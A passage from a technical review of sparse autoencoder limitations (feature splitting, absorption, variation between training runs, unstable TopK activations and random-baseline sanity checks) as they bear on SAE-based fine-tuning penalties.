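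### Splitting and absorption

A selective penalty works best if each feature stands for one concept wherever that concept appears. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) describes several ways SAE features fall short of this.

In feature splitting, a broad concept breaks up into narrower ones. Instead of one feature for punctuation, a large SAE may have separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. If the stored examples contain few question marks, a penalty on their active features may leave the question-mark feature free to drift, even if the old task depends on punctuation in general. Splitting can also make a penalty too strong. If ten features have nearly the same encoder direction, a penalty on every pre-activation counts drift along that direction about ten times.

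Ning and colleagues' mask partly accounts for feature splitting, because it spreads relevance from each feature to the ten features whose decoder directions are most similar to its own.

Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature stays in the dictionary but stops activating where a more specific feature covers the same input. For example, a feature for numbers may no longer activate on dates and percentages once those have their own features. Protecting the number feature would then leave dates unprotected, even though they fall under its label.

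An SAE can also merge concepts that often occur together, such as "red" and "triangle", into a single feature, because this leaves fewer features active than representing them separately. Protecting that feature for a task about triangles would also restrict how the model represents red.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce these problems by training nested dictionaries. The smallest group of features has to reconstruct the hidden state by itself, so it needs to keep the general concepts, while larger groups can add detail. Martin-Linares and Ling trained such SAEs on Gemma-2 2B over seven rounds, each time keeping the features that contributed most to predicting the next token, and ended with a core of 197 features. Each round began with the encoder directions selected in the previous one, so this result does not show that independent training runs would find the same features.

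### Different features from different training runs

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that training the same SAE twice on the same data may produce different concepts and sparse codes. How much this matters depends on how many of the features the penalty covers.

Suppose two training runs produce dictionaries with no feature in common, one with features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the other with features along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). If a penalty on squared drift covers both features, drift of (0.2, 0) adds 0.04 with either dictionary. If the penalty covers only the first feature of each, the same drift adds 0.04 with the first dictionary and 0.02 with the second, while drift of (0, 0.2) adds nothing with the first and 0.02 with the second. Selective penalties are therefore more sensitive to differences between training runs than penalties that cover every feature.

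A fair test would repeat the whole method with SAEs trained from several random seeds, because repeating only the fine-tuning with one SAE would miss the variation between SAEs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) instead tries to make the dictionaries more consistent by replacing the encoder with an optimisation that finds the best sparse code for each input. Using this in a fine-tuning penalty would require solving an optimisation problem for every token, which would probably be much slower than applying an encoder.

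Even with a single dictionary, the set of active features can be unstable. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each pair covering two neighbouring layers of a small Pythia language model. Setting one feature to zero in the earlier layer changed which features were active in the later layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. Reducing a feature by a tenth did so in 19 to 25 per cent of cases.

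This happens because many features lie close to the cutoff, and when a feature crosses it, its activation jumps between zero and about the cutoff value. When zeroing a feature changed the active set, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73 to 84 per cent of the squared change in activations. In two ReLU SAEs, where activations rise smoothly from zero, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5 per cent.

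Li found that these jumps exaggerate the change in the model: when decoded, the features that entered and left implied a larger change in the hidden state than actually occurred. This exaggeration can directly affect SAE-FT, because it penalises newly entering features.

### Tests against random baselines

An SAE can reconstruct a model's hidden states well without finding the features the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using artificial hidden states built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

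The features they did recover were almost all among the most common. If real SAEs have the same bias, a penalty would protect common properties of text better than rare ones, and a specialised skill could depend on features the dictionary never learned.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3 8B with parts of them fixed at random values. In one version the encoder directions were random, and in another the decoder directions were. In a third, the decoder directions could move, but only while their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or higher. The best of these baselines nearly matched fully trained SAEs on standard tests:

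| Test | Fully trained | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The SAE that explained 0.79 of the variance had a decoder that could move during training, and that decoder is far from random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have 36 per cent of its squared length in learned directions. SAEs with a fixed random encoder or decoder explained much less variance, 0.60 and 0.58 respectively. Learning therefore improves the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against SAEs.

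The version with a random encoder would be a good random control for SAE-FD, which still lacks one. Its learned thresholds make its features realistically sparse, but their directions carry no information about the model.
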